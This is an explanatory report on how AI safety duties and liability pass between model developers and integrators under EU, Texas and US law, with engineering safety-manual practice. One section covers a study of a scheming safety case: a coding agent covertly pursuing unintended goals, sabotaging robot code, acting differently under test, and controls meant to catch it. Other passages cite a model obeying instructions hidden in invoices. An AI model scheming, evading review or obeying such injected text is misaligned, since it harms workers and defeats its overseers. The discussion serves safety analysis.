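*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and deferred the high-risk duties. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products subject to EU product law, they apply from 2 August 2028. The recitals cite the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as the reason. The deferral covers Articles 16, 25 and 26. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

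The firm with the CV-ranking tool may have even longer to comply. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a type of system on the market before the deadline, later units of that type are exempt until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The same regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists EU product laws. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, the Act's high-risk duties apply alongside the product law. For those in Section B, such as aircraft and cars, hardly any of the duties apply directly, and lawmakers write matching requirements into the product law instead.

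This takes machinery out of Article 25(3), which covers only products in Section A. That paragraph makes a product's manufacturer the provider of a high-risk AI safety component that goes on the market with the product under the manufacturer's name. The rest of Article 25 no longer applies to AI safety components in machinery either. According to the operative text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only Article 6(1) on classification, Article 60a on real-world testing and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, along with some conditional rules on supervised trials.

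A robot cell might use an AI vision system that stops the arm when it detects a person. Article 25(3) would have made the integrator the provider of the vision system if the system was supplied with the cell under the integrator's name. Without Article 25(3), the integrator still has the central duty, because it is the manufacturer of the finished machine and is responsible for its safety.

The duties around the vision system change more. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, which has to apply by 2 August 2028. The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The list omits Article 25, which provides for written agreements between providers and their suppliers, and Article 26, on deployers. Any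 duty on employers to appoint a competent overseer for the vision system may therefore have to come from workplace safety law.

The move affects only AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. If the cell's cameras also ranked operators by how quickly they swapped the trays, the AI Act's own duties would apply to that ranking from 2 December 2027, because Annex III lists monitoring of workers' performance.

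### Safety components that learn

The Machinery Regulation already contains rules on machine learning, which apply from January 2027, long before the delegated act has to apply. The manufacturer of an ordinary light curtain may do its own conformity assessment if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" are in a stricter category and always need assessment by a notified body. If the learning system is built into a machine and not sold separately, the notified body assesses only that system.

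The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and the machine must not change its own settings or rules during learning in any way that could create a hazard. A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. These requirements restore some of the predictability that learning takes away, because an engineer can still work out how far the arm can reach, whatever the software learns. An integrator could similarly cap what the payment assistant can pay in a day, although the AI Act doesn't require it.

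The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after installation or also those whose parameters are fixed once training ends. The vast majority of deployed systems have fixed parameters. If the term covers only systems that keep learning, a vision system with fixed parameters could be treated like the light curtain, and its manufacturer could do the assessment itself wherever suitable standards exist. AI in a product is high-risk under the AI Act only if the product needs a third-party assessment, so the meaning of "self-evolving" may also determine whether the requirements of the future delegated act apply to the system.

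The two laws also define "safety component" differently. In the Machinery Regulation, it is a part that is sold separately and that the machine can function without. In the AI Act, as amended in July, it is a component that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Arthur Cox reports that under the draft guidelines, only the AI Act's definition counts for high-risk classification. A vision system that an integrator develops for its own cell could therefore be a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation.

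### The case for moving machinery and the unions' objection

The industry objects to duplicate assessments. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, explains that a manufacturer could have faced one conformity assessment for an AI safety component under the AI Act and another for the complete machine under machinery law. After the move there should in principle be only one, which fits how integrators already assess robot cells.

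The duplication was partly avoidable, though, because the AI Act already let manufacturers include its risk and quality management in the systems they run for other product laws, as stated in the recitals of the amending regulation. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, make the same point for the European Trade Union Confederation and attribute the change to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. They object that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will carry over the safeguards. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, but a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

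Ståhl and Romani call the period until August 2028 a regulatory lay-by. On timing alone, this is somewhat unfair, since the AI Act's duties for products that stayed in Section A, such as medical devices, start on the same day. The larger risk is that the delegated act will be late or weak. The duties for medical devices will start in 2028 without further legislation, but those for machinery depend on the Commission finishing its text and on neither the European Parliament nor the Council objecting to it.

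The unions also imagine a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a person, with no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. Their objection is strong here, even though the Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving control systems to record data about safety-related decisions and manufacturers to provide for the data to be kept for a year. The data serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so this rule gives neither the driver nor the safety representative a right to see them. If the brake's software stopped learning before delivery, the duty to record may not apply at all.

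### Developers and deployers in Texas

Texas divides the roles more simply. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers, who create AI systems available in the state, and deployers, who put them into use there. A firm that turns a chatbot into a tool for screening applicants could be a developer, a deployer or both.

The label matters less in Texas than in the EU, because neither role gives private firms a general duty to assess a system before using it. The Texas law mainly prohibits developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as unlawful discrimination, and a worse outcome for a protected group is not enough to prove intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and must first allow 60 days to fix a violation. A developer also has a defence if somebody else used its system in a prohibited way.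 A Texan firm that never tested its screening tool, and meant no harm, would probably not have broken this law. In the EU, the missing assessment will itself be a violation from December 2027, unless the tool was on the market before then.

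## Liability when a sound component ends up in a harmful product

Machinery law and the AI Act impose duties that apply before anyone gets hurt, while liability law determines who pays afterwards. That is hardest to settle when each supplier can show that its own part worked as described. American courts and the EU approach this problem differently, and a hypothetical case helps to compare them.

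A firm sells automatic pill dispensers to people who live alone. The dispensers use another company's foundation model to read messages from pharmacies and set the doses. The model misreads about one message in a thousand, which is no more than its developer has stated, and the firm lets it change doses without a pharmacist's approval. At 20,000 messages a month, about 20 errors go unchecked. One of them doubles a patient's dose and puts the patient in hospital. By assumption, the model is sound, and the firm's mistake as integrator was to give it too much permission.

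### The American component-parts rule

The usual statement of the American rule is section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A Restatement is a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges and lawyers. It becomes law in a state only if the courts there adopt it. In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 as an accurate statement of Tennessee law.

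The law firm Thompson Coe's *Component Suppliers* gives two ways a supplier can be liable under section 5 for harm that the finished product causes. One is that the component itself is defective and causes the harm. The other is that the supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. Otherwise, the supplier is not liable, however dangerous the finished product is. According to *The Buck Stops Here*, a Florida Bar Journal article, this protection also covers claims that the supplier failed to warn about dangers of the finished product.

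The main argument for the rule is that the integrator already knows what it is building, while a supplier whose part has thousands of uses would have to study each one and warn the people affected, which might make the part too expensive to sell. This argument also applies to foundation models, but less strongly. A company that makes screws rarely learns where they end up, but a developer that serves its model over the internet processes every message from the dispenser and might be able to tell that the model is setting doses.

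Under section 5, the dispenser firm, not the model's developer, would probably have to compensate the patient. But this depends on a court agreeing that the model is sound, and there is no accepted error rate below which a model counts as free of defects. The patient's lawyer would argue that a model that misreads one prescription in a thousand is defective, whatever its developer has published. Even if the model was sound, the developer could be liable for its part in the integration if its engineers had helped design the dispenser and had advised the firm to drop the pharmacist's approval.

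Courts do not apply the rule uniformly. Fischer (2002), a law professor, wrote that the cases on component suppliers "often appear confused and contradictory". Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier’s Duty to Warn* (2021), from another law firm, describes an exception that the US Supreme Court made in 2019 for maritime asbestos claims. The case concerned Navy ship pumps, blowers and turbines that needed asbestos insulation or parts to work as intended. By analogy, a developer whose model could work only with dangerous permissions would have a weak claim to the usual protection, but the model in the dispenser works well with a pharmacist checking it.

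### The Holbrook litigation

The death of Wanda Holbrook, the technician mentioned earlier, led to a lawsuit against robot makers and integrators. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), Flex-N-Gate, an affiliate of her employer, had a contract to supply trailer hitch assemblies for Ford pickup trucks. It bought robots from FANUC and hired Prodomax, a Canadian integrator, to turn them into automated assembly lines. Retractable walls divided the line where she died into zones. To enter a zone, a technician had to press a button at its door, which stopped the robots inside and raised the walls around it while the other zones kept running.

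On 7 July 2015, a robot from zone 150 jammed while reaching over the lowered wall into zone 140. To free it, Holbrook had to enter zone 140. She should have gone out and requested entry at that zone's door, but she climbed over the wall, so zone 140 still had power and the wall between it and zone 130 stayed down. The sensors in zone 140 then apparently registered a full fixture as empty, which could happen if a part moved by as little as four millimetres. A robot from zone 130 came in with the next part and crushed her head. Within hours, the line had new programming that stopped all three zones when any one door was opened.

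In the Holbrook case, the court described no fault in the robot that hit the worker, although Law360's news timeline, *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, calls the robot "faulty". As far as the court's opinion shows, the robot followed the line's program, and the dispute was about how the zones were programmed.

Her husband sued five companies in March 2017. Courthouse News reported that, according to the complaint, three of them had made the robots and the other two had helped install them. An amended complaint raised the number of defendants to six.

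| Defendant | Role | How the claims ended |
|---|---|---|
| FANUC Corporation and FANUC America | Robot maker | The parties agreed to dismiss them in June 2021 |
| Nachi Robotic Systems and Lincoln Electric | Robot makers, according to the complaint | One won summary judgment in August 2019; both were out of the case by September 2021 |
| Flex-N-Gate | Bought the robots and ordered the line | Won summary judgment in September 2021 |
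| Prodomax | Integrator | Defeated the negligence claim in September 2021, but four product liability claims continued |

A court grants summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, when the facts that matter are not in genuine dispute. *It Wasn’t Me* (2019), the law firm Butler Snow's account of the 2019 ruling, doesn't name the robot maker that won, but it must have been Nachi or Lincoln, because FANUC stayed in the case until 2021. An engineer from the company inspected the site and found none of the company's robots near the accident. The judge held that a company whose products were not involved had owed Holbrook no duty.

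None of the robot makers is known to have left the case because of section 5. One had no robot at the scene, and FANUC left by agreement, without a ruling on whether its robots were defective. The case still matches the pattern of the component-parts rule, since the claims that lasted longest were against the companies that had ordered and built the line.

Prodomax argued that it wasn't liable because Holbrook had misused the line. Under Michigan's product liability statute, this defence fails if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. Prodomax's engineering manager had testified that the walls, even when lowered, were meant to stop people crossing between zones. The Michigan court concluded that Prodomax had foreseen exactly what happened, and let the product liability claims continue. The court didn't decide that the line was defective, and said the line might have been "as safe as could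 be reasonably expected". Law360's timeline ends with this ruling and gives no final result for the claims against Prodomax.

The court also held that the program controlling the line was a product, or at least part of the line's design, even though the programming was finished only after installation at the plant. This helped the defendants because product liability became the only available claim, and Michigan caps the damages for it unless the defendant was grossly negligent. Flex-N-Gate left the case because both sides agreed that it was neither a manufacturer nor a seller under the statute. On the same reasoning, the dispenser firm's permission settings would be part of the dispenser's design. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) cautions that the decision may be an outlier, since courts have largely found that software is not a product.

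### Google as a component maker in *Garcia*

A plaintiff used the component-parts rule against a company further up the supply chain in a case over Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of using the app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, the company's two founders, and Google, where the founders had previously worked on language models.

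Google asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, partly because it had not made or distributed the app. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the component claim go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). Garcia alleged that the app's underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google". The court reasoned that Google had not supplied a component if this meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had already made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and the court accepted this as enough.

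The court then considered whether Google had substantially participated in the integration. Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed without the specialised chips that Google's cloud service provided, and the court found that this supported her theory. It contrasted her case with an earlier one in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, and joint design alone had not amounted to substantial participation. Garcia also identified a defect that came from the integration, which was that the model's humanlike manner led her son to read too much into its words.

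The reasoning about chips is the weakest part of the order. An app also can't exist without electricity, but the power company doesn't take part in its design. If providing essential computing power were enough, almost every developer that hosts its own model would count as participating in its customers' integrations, including the developer of the model in the pill dispenser. In *Garcia*, the court also considered alleged contributions to the design itself.

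In the order, the court decided only that Garcia's claim against Google was plausible, not that Google was liable. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a claim at this stage, the court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. To win, Garcia would have had to prove that Google had supplied part of the app and that this had caused her son's death. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported that Google denied having created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

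Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The component theory had survived one early challenge, but the parties agreed to settle before the evidence was tested.

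In the May 2025 order, the court treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not from the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The patient with the pill dispenser has an easier case on this point, because the complaint is about a machine that gave out the wrong number of pills. If the same model had only stated a wrong dose in a chat window, the developer could have argued that the harm came from words rather than the product's design.

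### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU has settled much of this by statute. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it to "after 8 December". The 1985 directive still covers older products.

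Software is a product under the new rules, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but information is not, so a wrong dose in a chat window could be a difficult case in Europe too. A component can be any item, "tangible or intangible", that is integrated into or connected with a product, a definition broad enough to include a foundation model. The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If the dispenser firm had built in a model supplied that way, only the firm could be liable for the model's defects.

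A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A dispenser that doubles doses without any check would very probably fail this test, and a warning on the box wouldn't change that. The dispenser firm couldn't avoid liability by blaming the model either, because the maker of the whole product is also liable for defective components it builds in.

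The developer is liable only if the model was itself defective and made the dispenser defective. Normally the patient has to prove this. But a court must presume a defect if proving it would be excessively difficult and the patient shows that one is likely. According to the recitals, claimants don't have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. A developer with a sound model could therefore still have to rebut a presumption that the model is defective.

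If it can't, Article 11(1)(f) provides another defence. The maker of a defective component is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design, or to instructions the product's manufacturer gave to the component's maker. The developer would rely on the first ground, since removing the pharmacist's approval was a decision about the dispenser's design. The second covers, for example, a part made to a customer's faulty specification. A prompt that the dispenser firm writes for the model instructs the model, not its developer, so it more naturally counts as part of the dispenser's design.

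The defence is less certain if both companies contributed. Suppose the developer's latest update made the model misread one message in fifty, while the dispenser firm still had nobody checking the doses. The developer couldn't argue that the defect arose after the dispenser went on sale, because the Directive excludes that argument for software updates within the manufacturer's control. It could still blame the dispenser's design for lacking a pharmacist's check, but the Directive doesn't specify how much of the defect must be attributable to the design. If the defence failed and the patient lost €60,000, the patient could claim the full sum from either company, and whichever one paid could seek a contribution from the other. If the dispenser firm had gone bankrupt, the developer might have to bear the whole amount.

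American and EU law therefore lead to much the same result when the model is clearly sound and the permission is clearly excessive, and the integrator pays. They differ more when the developer helped with the integration, because the Directive has no equivalent of the American rule on substantial participation. Under the Directive, a developer whose engineers advised the firm to drop the pharmacist's approval would not be liable as the maker of a defective component if its model was sound. The patient would have to show that the developer was in effect a manufacturer of the dispenser, or sue under national negligence law, which the Directive leaves in place.

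A company whose payment assistant sends money to a thief cannot claim compensation under the Directive, because only natural persons can claim and the recitals exclude purely economic loss. Unless some other law applies, what the company can recover from the assistant's builder, and what the builder can recover from the model's developer, depends on their contracts.

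## What a supplier must tell an integrator

A contract can settle who pays when the payment assistant sends money to a thief, but to prevent the loss, the assistant's builder needs to know how the model fails and what its developer assumed when testing it. Suppliers of safety-related machine parts routinely give their customers this information in writing. Model developers do so much less often, and EU law only partly requires them to.

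### Documents that state conditions

EU machinery law requires a robot arm's assembly instructions to describe the conditions an integrator must meet to build the arm into a machine safely. For the castings cell, these conditions might include the maximum load, the strength of the floor bolts and how to wire a light curtain to the protective stop. Under the current Machinery Directive, the instructions become part of the finished machine's technical file.

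Three other standards call for similar documents. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI developers build on all of them.

ISO 26262, the standard for electronic safety in road vehicles, has rules for a "safety element out of context", a part that a supplier designs before knowing which car it will go into. For example, a chip maker might assume that the car will have a separate timer that restarts the chip if it hangs. The chip maker records this as an assumption of use, and the carmaker's engineers must check whether their car has such a timer. If it doesn't, they can add one, choose another chip or ask for a new analysis.

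Under the railway signalling standard EN 50129, a supplier writes a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It includes "safety-related application conditions", the rules that others must follow for the argument to hold. An integrator who can't meet a condition through design can pass it on to the railway, for example as a maintenance rule.

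IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, requires a safety manual that identifies the exact version of the part, lists the ways it can fail and how often, and states the limits on its use. Some of the figures hold only if the integrator does what the supplier assumed, so those assumptions become duties for the integrator.

Suppose a factory buys a valve to cut off the gas when a furnace overheats. The valve's only dangerous fault is to stick open, which happens at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Nobody notices until someone tests the valve or the furnace overheats. A fault that occurs between two tests lasts, on average, for half the interval between them, so the chance that the valve is stuck when the factory needs it is roughly:

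chance of failure = failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The chance is about 0.0044, or 1 in 228, with a test every year (8,760 hours), and about 0.022, or 1 in 46, with a test every five years. IEC 61508 grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4. For a function that people seldom need, level 2 requires a chance below 1 in 100, and level 1 requires one below 1 in 10.

The supplier can therefore claim level 2 only by assuming that someone tests the valve more often than every 20,000 hours (about two years and three months), and must state that assumption in the safety manual. An integrator who relies on the claim must make the test possible, perhaps with a bypass line that keeps the furnace running, and include the test in the user's handbook. If the factory can stop the furnace only every five years and has no bypass, the integrator needs a better valve or a second one.

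### What the AI Act requires model developers to pass on

According to the European Commission's *Recital 101*, integrators need to understand a model well, both to build it into their products and to meet their own legal duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* therefore requires a model's provider to give integrators documentation that enables them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well, and that contains at least the items in Annex XII.

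The European Commission's *Annex XII* mostly lists what a software engineer needs to get the model running. It includes the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it suits, the acceptable use policy, the number of parameters, the licence, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, the tools required for integration, and the origin of the training and testing data. It does not include failure modes, test results or the conditions under which a safety finding holds. The builder of the payment assistant would therefore not learn from it how often the model obeys instructions hidden in invoices.

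Providers do have to document their test results, but they only have to give them to the AI Office and national authorities, on request. An integrator could reasonably argue that a "good understanding" of a model's limitations requires seeing some results, since Annex XII sets only a minimum. But the phrase is vague, and providers may protect trade secrets. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) likens the documentation to a model card, a standard summary of a model's uses, performance, known risks and failure modes, and concludes that the Act ensures integrators get what they need for their own risk management. That conclusion does not hold, because Annex XII does not require such a card.

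Article 53 also exempts open-source models whose parameters are public, unless they pose systemic risk. A firm that builds on a small open model may therefore have no right to any documentation under this article.

Since July 2026, integrators who think a model provider has broken these rules have been able to complain to the European Commission through its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They must identify themselves and give reasons, but the Commission handles complaints confidentially.

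Article 25 requires something closer to a safety manual, but only for high-risk systems. Paragraph 2 covers firms that start from another company's finished AI system and become the provider of a high-risk one. A July 2026 amendment specifies what the original provider must supply where relevant. The AI Act Service Desk lists technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". With that access, the company that turned a general chat system into a CV-ranking tool could test the tool on its own job descriptions and rely less on the supplier's examples.

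But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The chat system's supplier could probably do this with one sentence in its terms. The company with the ranking tool would then have to meet its duties as a provider without the supplier's list of failure modes.

A fair argument for the exemption is that a supplier shouldn't have to support a use it has ruled out. Robot makers also exclude uses, but they still have to supply assembly instructions with every arm, whereas a chat system's supplier can use the exemption to avoid the duty altogether. The supplier also loses little business by ruling out high-risk uses, since most of its customers have none in mind.

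Paragraph 4 doesn't contain this exemption. When a firm supplies a model, tool or other component for another firm's high-risk system, the two must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the system's provider needs to comply fully with the Act. A developer that sells a bare model can't avoid this duty just by declaring high-risk use off limits, although its licence may forbid the customer to build such a system.

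Paragraph 4 exempts open-source tools but not open-source general-purpose models. It is unclear how a firm that downloads a model from a public website would get the model's developer to sign an agreement. Even if the supplier is willing, the paragraph leaves the details to negotiation, and a small integrator has little leverage over a large developer. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, which would help, but using them would be voluntary.

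Neither paragraph will help the builder of the payment assistant, because the assistant isn't high-risk.

### What suppliers publish

Integrators depend on what suppliers publish unless a contract entitles them to more information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement) as of 31 December 2025. The researchers looked for eight kinds of information on each agent's safety, evaluation and social impact, and found nothing public for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. The developers of 25 of the agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23.

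An integrator would be most interested in tests of the whole agent, including its tools and scaffold. A system card is a published report on a system's testing and safeguards. Only four agents had one that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The gaps were largest for the 13 enterprise platforms, on which businesses build their own agents. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 66% of the safety entries on these platforms, compared with 44% for chat products. Seven of the 13 offered guardrails that customers could set up but had no documented sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had tested the security of its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform can't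 anticipate every use and the business can't inspect the model, so each lacks information the other has.

An empty entry in the index doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. The index covers only public sources, and a supplier may share more with customers in confidence. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 requests for a response led to substantive comments.

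Model developers publish more about testing, though often not enough for an integrator to use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop may be due to new indicators and the addition of companies such as Alibaba and xAI, but some developers did become less open. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. A firm that fine-tunes a model needs that figure to apply the one-third threshold exactly.

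Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that IBM scored 95 for transparency, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each and shared no information about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. Most developers published evaluations. But Wan and colleagues found that developers often described their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and that no company adequately disclosed how much its test material overlapped with its training data. If the test invoices were in a model's training data, its score is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones.

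The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Perhaps business customers ask for documentation and get it, although the index can't establish the cause.

### RobotCorp's attempt to reuse a safety case

Barrett and colleagues examined how much use an integrator could make of a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. The case was about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that the people deploying it did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 could not cause severe harm this way because it lacked stealth, the ability to act without being caught, and situational awareness, the ability to know and use facts about itself and its surroundings.

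For twelve weeks, a four-person team played the staff of RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share workspaces with people in places such as car factories and laboratories. Some wrote the safety argument, and others played the manager who had to rely on it. RobotCorp's chief executive wanted a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The company already had an adequate safety case for code written by people, so the team focused on what the agent would add. They tried to use DeepMind's case as the supplier's part of the argument.

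DeepMind's "inability" case, meant to show that the model couldn't do the harm, didn't transfer to customers. The case covered deployments inside Google, where DeepMind could assume good oversight, but a customer gets the model without that oversight. Barrett and colleagues argue that it was therefore really a control case, which relies partly on safeguards.

The harm threshold was also much too high for RobotCorp. An earlier review led by Barrett took DeepMind's "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp set its limit at $10 million and counted any death as unacceptable. If the agent sabotaged a robot's program and caused a $200 million loss, DeepMind's claim would still be true, but the loss would be twenty times RobotCorp's limit.

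Several objections remained unresolved, some of them raised by DeepMind's own researchers. The human scores in the stealth tests were so noisy that the comparison between people and the model was reversed on two of the five tasks. A model that recognised a test might also behave differently during it. A deployed agent's tools, memory and scaffold might give it stealth that the tested model lacked, which matters to anyone who builds on a model.

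The first two reasons follow from the scope of DeepMind's claim, so they don't depend on the role play. They don't mean DeepMind made a mistake, because it never offered the case to customers. The third reason depends more on judgement, and Barrett had already led a critical review of the same case.

### How the team changed its system and its decision

The original plan was to use Gemini 2.5 throughout the company, but the team first limited the agent to writing code in product development. The team then widened the system it was assessing to include the agent's scaffold and permissions, the checks on its code, and protective features of the robots. The base model stayed outside this system. RobotCorp relied on it but did not vouch for it.

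The team had inherited DeepMind's assumption that ordinary company oversight would work as well against an AI agent as against human employees. They withdrew this argument because it included nothing measurable. Instead, RobotCorp would have to test its own oversight by planting harmful changes in the code and showing that its checks caught at least a set share of them before they entered the product, without too many false alarms. The planted changes had to represent an opponent that codes at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the whole review process and can spread an attack over many small changes.

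The team specified five controls to meet this target:

- A gate blocks any change that doesn't match an approved requirement.
- Several different tools, which the agent cannot alter, check the code.
- Another check looks at all the agent's changes together, in case an attack is spread across them.
- Two people review each safety-relevant change without first seeing the agent's explanation of it.
- If RobotCorp confirms scheming, it suspends the agent and quarantines its code.

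If bad code got through all of these, physical limits on the robots that no software can override would still have to prevent injury.

The argument applied only to one combination of model version, scaffold and permissions. If any of these changed, the agent could propose code but not add it to the product until RobotCorp had repeated the checks. A factory following the same rule would keep its robot idle after fitting a new gripper until someone had recalculated the distance to the light curtain.

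RobotCorp also set a target of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months. The team split this into 1 in 20,000 for human malice, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, but it never derived the total from anything. The draft also assigns the whole scheming allowance to harm through product code, which leaves nothing for harm through the company's finance or contract systems.

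The team couldn't justify deploying even the redrawn system, because nobody had built or tested the new controls. The head of product development would therefore decide only whether to pay for building the controls and gathering the evidence, leaving deployment to a later review. A decision to fund this work is much easier to reverse than a decision to deploy, though the team hadn't compared the cost of the controls with the productivity that the agent might bring.

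The trial shows what work falls to an integrator, but not whether the controls would be effective. RobotCorp is fictional, and its safety case lists nearly all the evidence for the new controls as still to be gathered. The team also left human misuse and the agent's honest mistakes to other safety cases, which it didn't write, and didn't analyze the remaining risk. The team mainly wanted to test a method for recording how well decision-makers understand a safety argument, so it developed RobotCorp's case only as far as that test required.

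### What RobotCorp would have needed

Barrett and colleagues ask developers to supply a component safety case with their models. It would state the conditions under which each claim holds and what those conditions require of the integrator. It would describe how the model can fail or be attacked, and analyze its reliability. It would also include capability test results for an identified configuration, which integrators can use to decide how strong an opponent to simulate in their own tests.

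A true inability case would be the most convenient, because it would hold regardless of the customer's oversight. Barrett and colleagues expect such cases to fail for the most capable models. They know of no case that shows a model is safe everywhere because its goals are sound, though such a case would also transfer. Most integrators are therefore left to design their own controls and prove that those controls work.

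A developer could already provide some of what RobotCorp needed. The example below is a safety manual for an invented model, written for the builder of the payment assistant. The last column is a judgement of what a willing developer could supply now, which is more than most developers publish.

| Entry | Specimen text | Can a developer fill it in today? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Model M, version 4.1, fixed on 1 December 2026 | Yes, if the developer keeps the version unchanged |
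| Intended tasks | Reading and summarising business documents | Yes; Annex XII requires it |
| Interfaces | Accepts text and images; can call outside tools | Yes; Annex XII requires most of it |
| Excluded uses | Must not approve payments without a human check | Yes |
| Test result | Obeyed hidden instructions in 12 of 4,000 test documents | Yes, for the developer's own tests |
| Test conditions | The prompts, tools and scaffold used; overlap with training data | Mostly; overlap is harder to establish |
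| Known failure modes | More likely to obey instructions that look like supplier notices | Partly; nobody can show that the list is complete |
| Conditions of use | A person approves every new account number | Partly; the developer can state conditions but not show that they are sufficient |
| Attacker's strength | Results of attacks by skilled testers, with time and tools allowed | Partly; stronger attackers may do better |
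| Failure rate in use | Highest rate for any invoice the assistant may receive | No |
| Combination with other safeguards | Failure rate of the model and a given filter together | No; this needs tests of the actual combination |
| Effect of updates | Which results still hold for version 4.2 | No, not without repeating the tests |

The missing failure rate is the biggest difference from the valve. The rate of 12 in 4,000, or 0.3%, comes from test documents the developer chose, whereas a thief chooses the invoices. Even if the thief's invoices were no more effective than the test documents, and each attempt were independent, 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A thief who learned from the failures would probably need fewer. The valve's supplier doesn't have this problem, because the furnace's demands on the valve aren't timed to coincide with the valve being stuck.

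The condition about new account numbers is useful even without that rate. If the developer writes it into the manual, the assistant's builder must either add the approval step or find another reason to believe the assistant is safe without it.

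## When guarantees about parts add up to a guarantee about the whole

An integrator who has a safety manual for every part still has to work out which guarantees about the finished system follow from the manuals. A machine is free of lead if all its parts are, but it may be too heavy for one person to lift even if each part is light enough. A property is *compositional* if the whole is sure to have it whenever each part has it and the engineers follow stated rules for joining the parts.

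### Contracts between parts

An *assume-guarantee contract* is a pair (A, G). The supplier promises that the component will do G as long as its surroundings satisfy A, and promises nothing if they don't. In *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), A concerns the component's inputs and G concerns its outputs.

The purpose of such contracts is to let suppliers work separately. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, want parts that each meet their own contract to meet the system's contract once someone puts them together. That requires a rule for calculating the system's contract. Most of the same researchers give one in *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015). For two contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), the combined contract (A, G) is:

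G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

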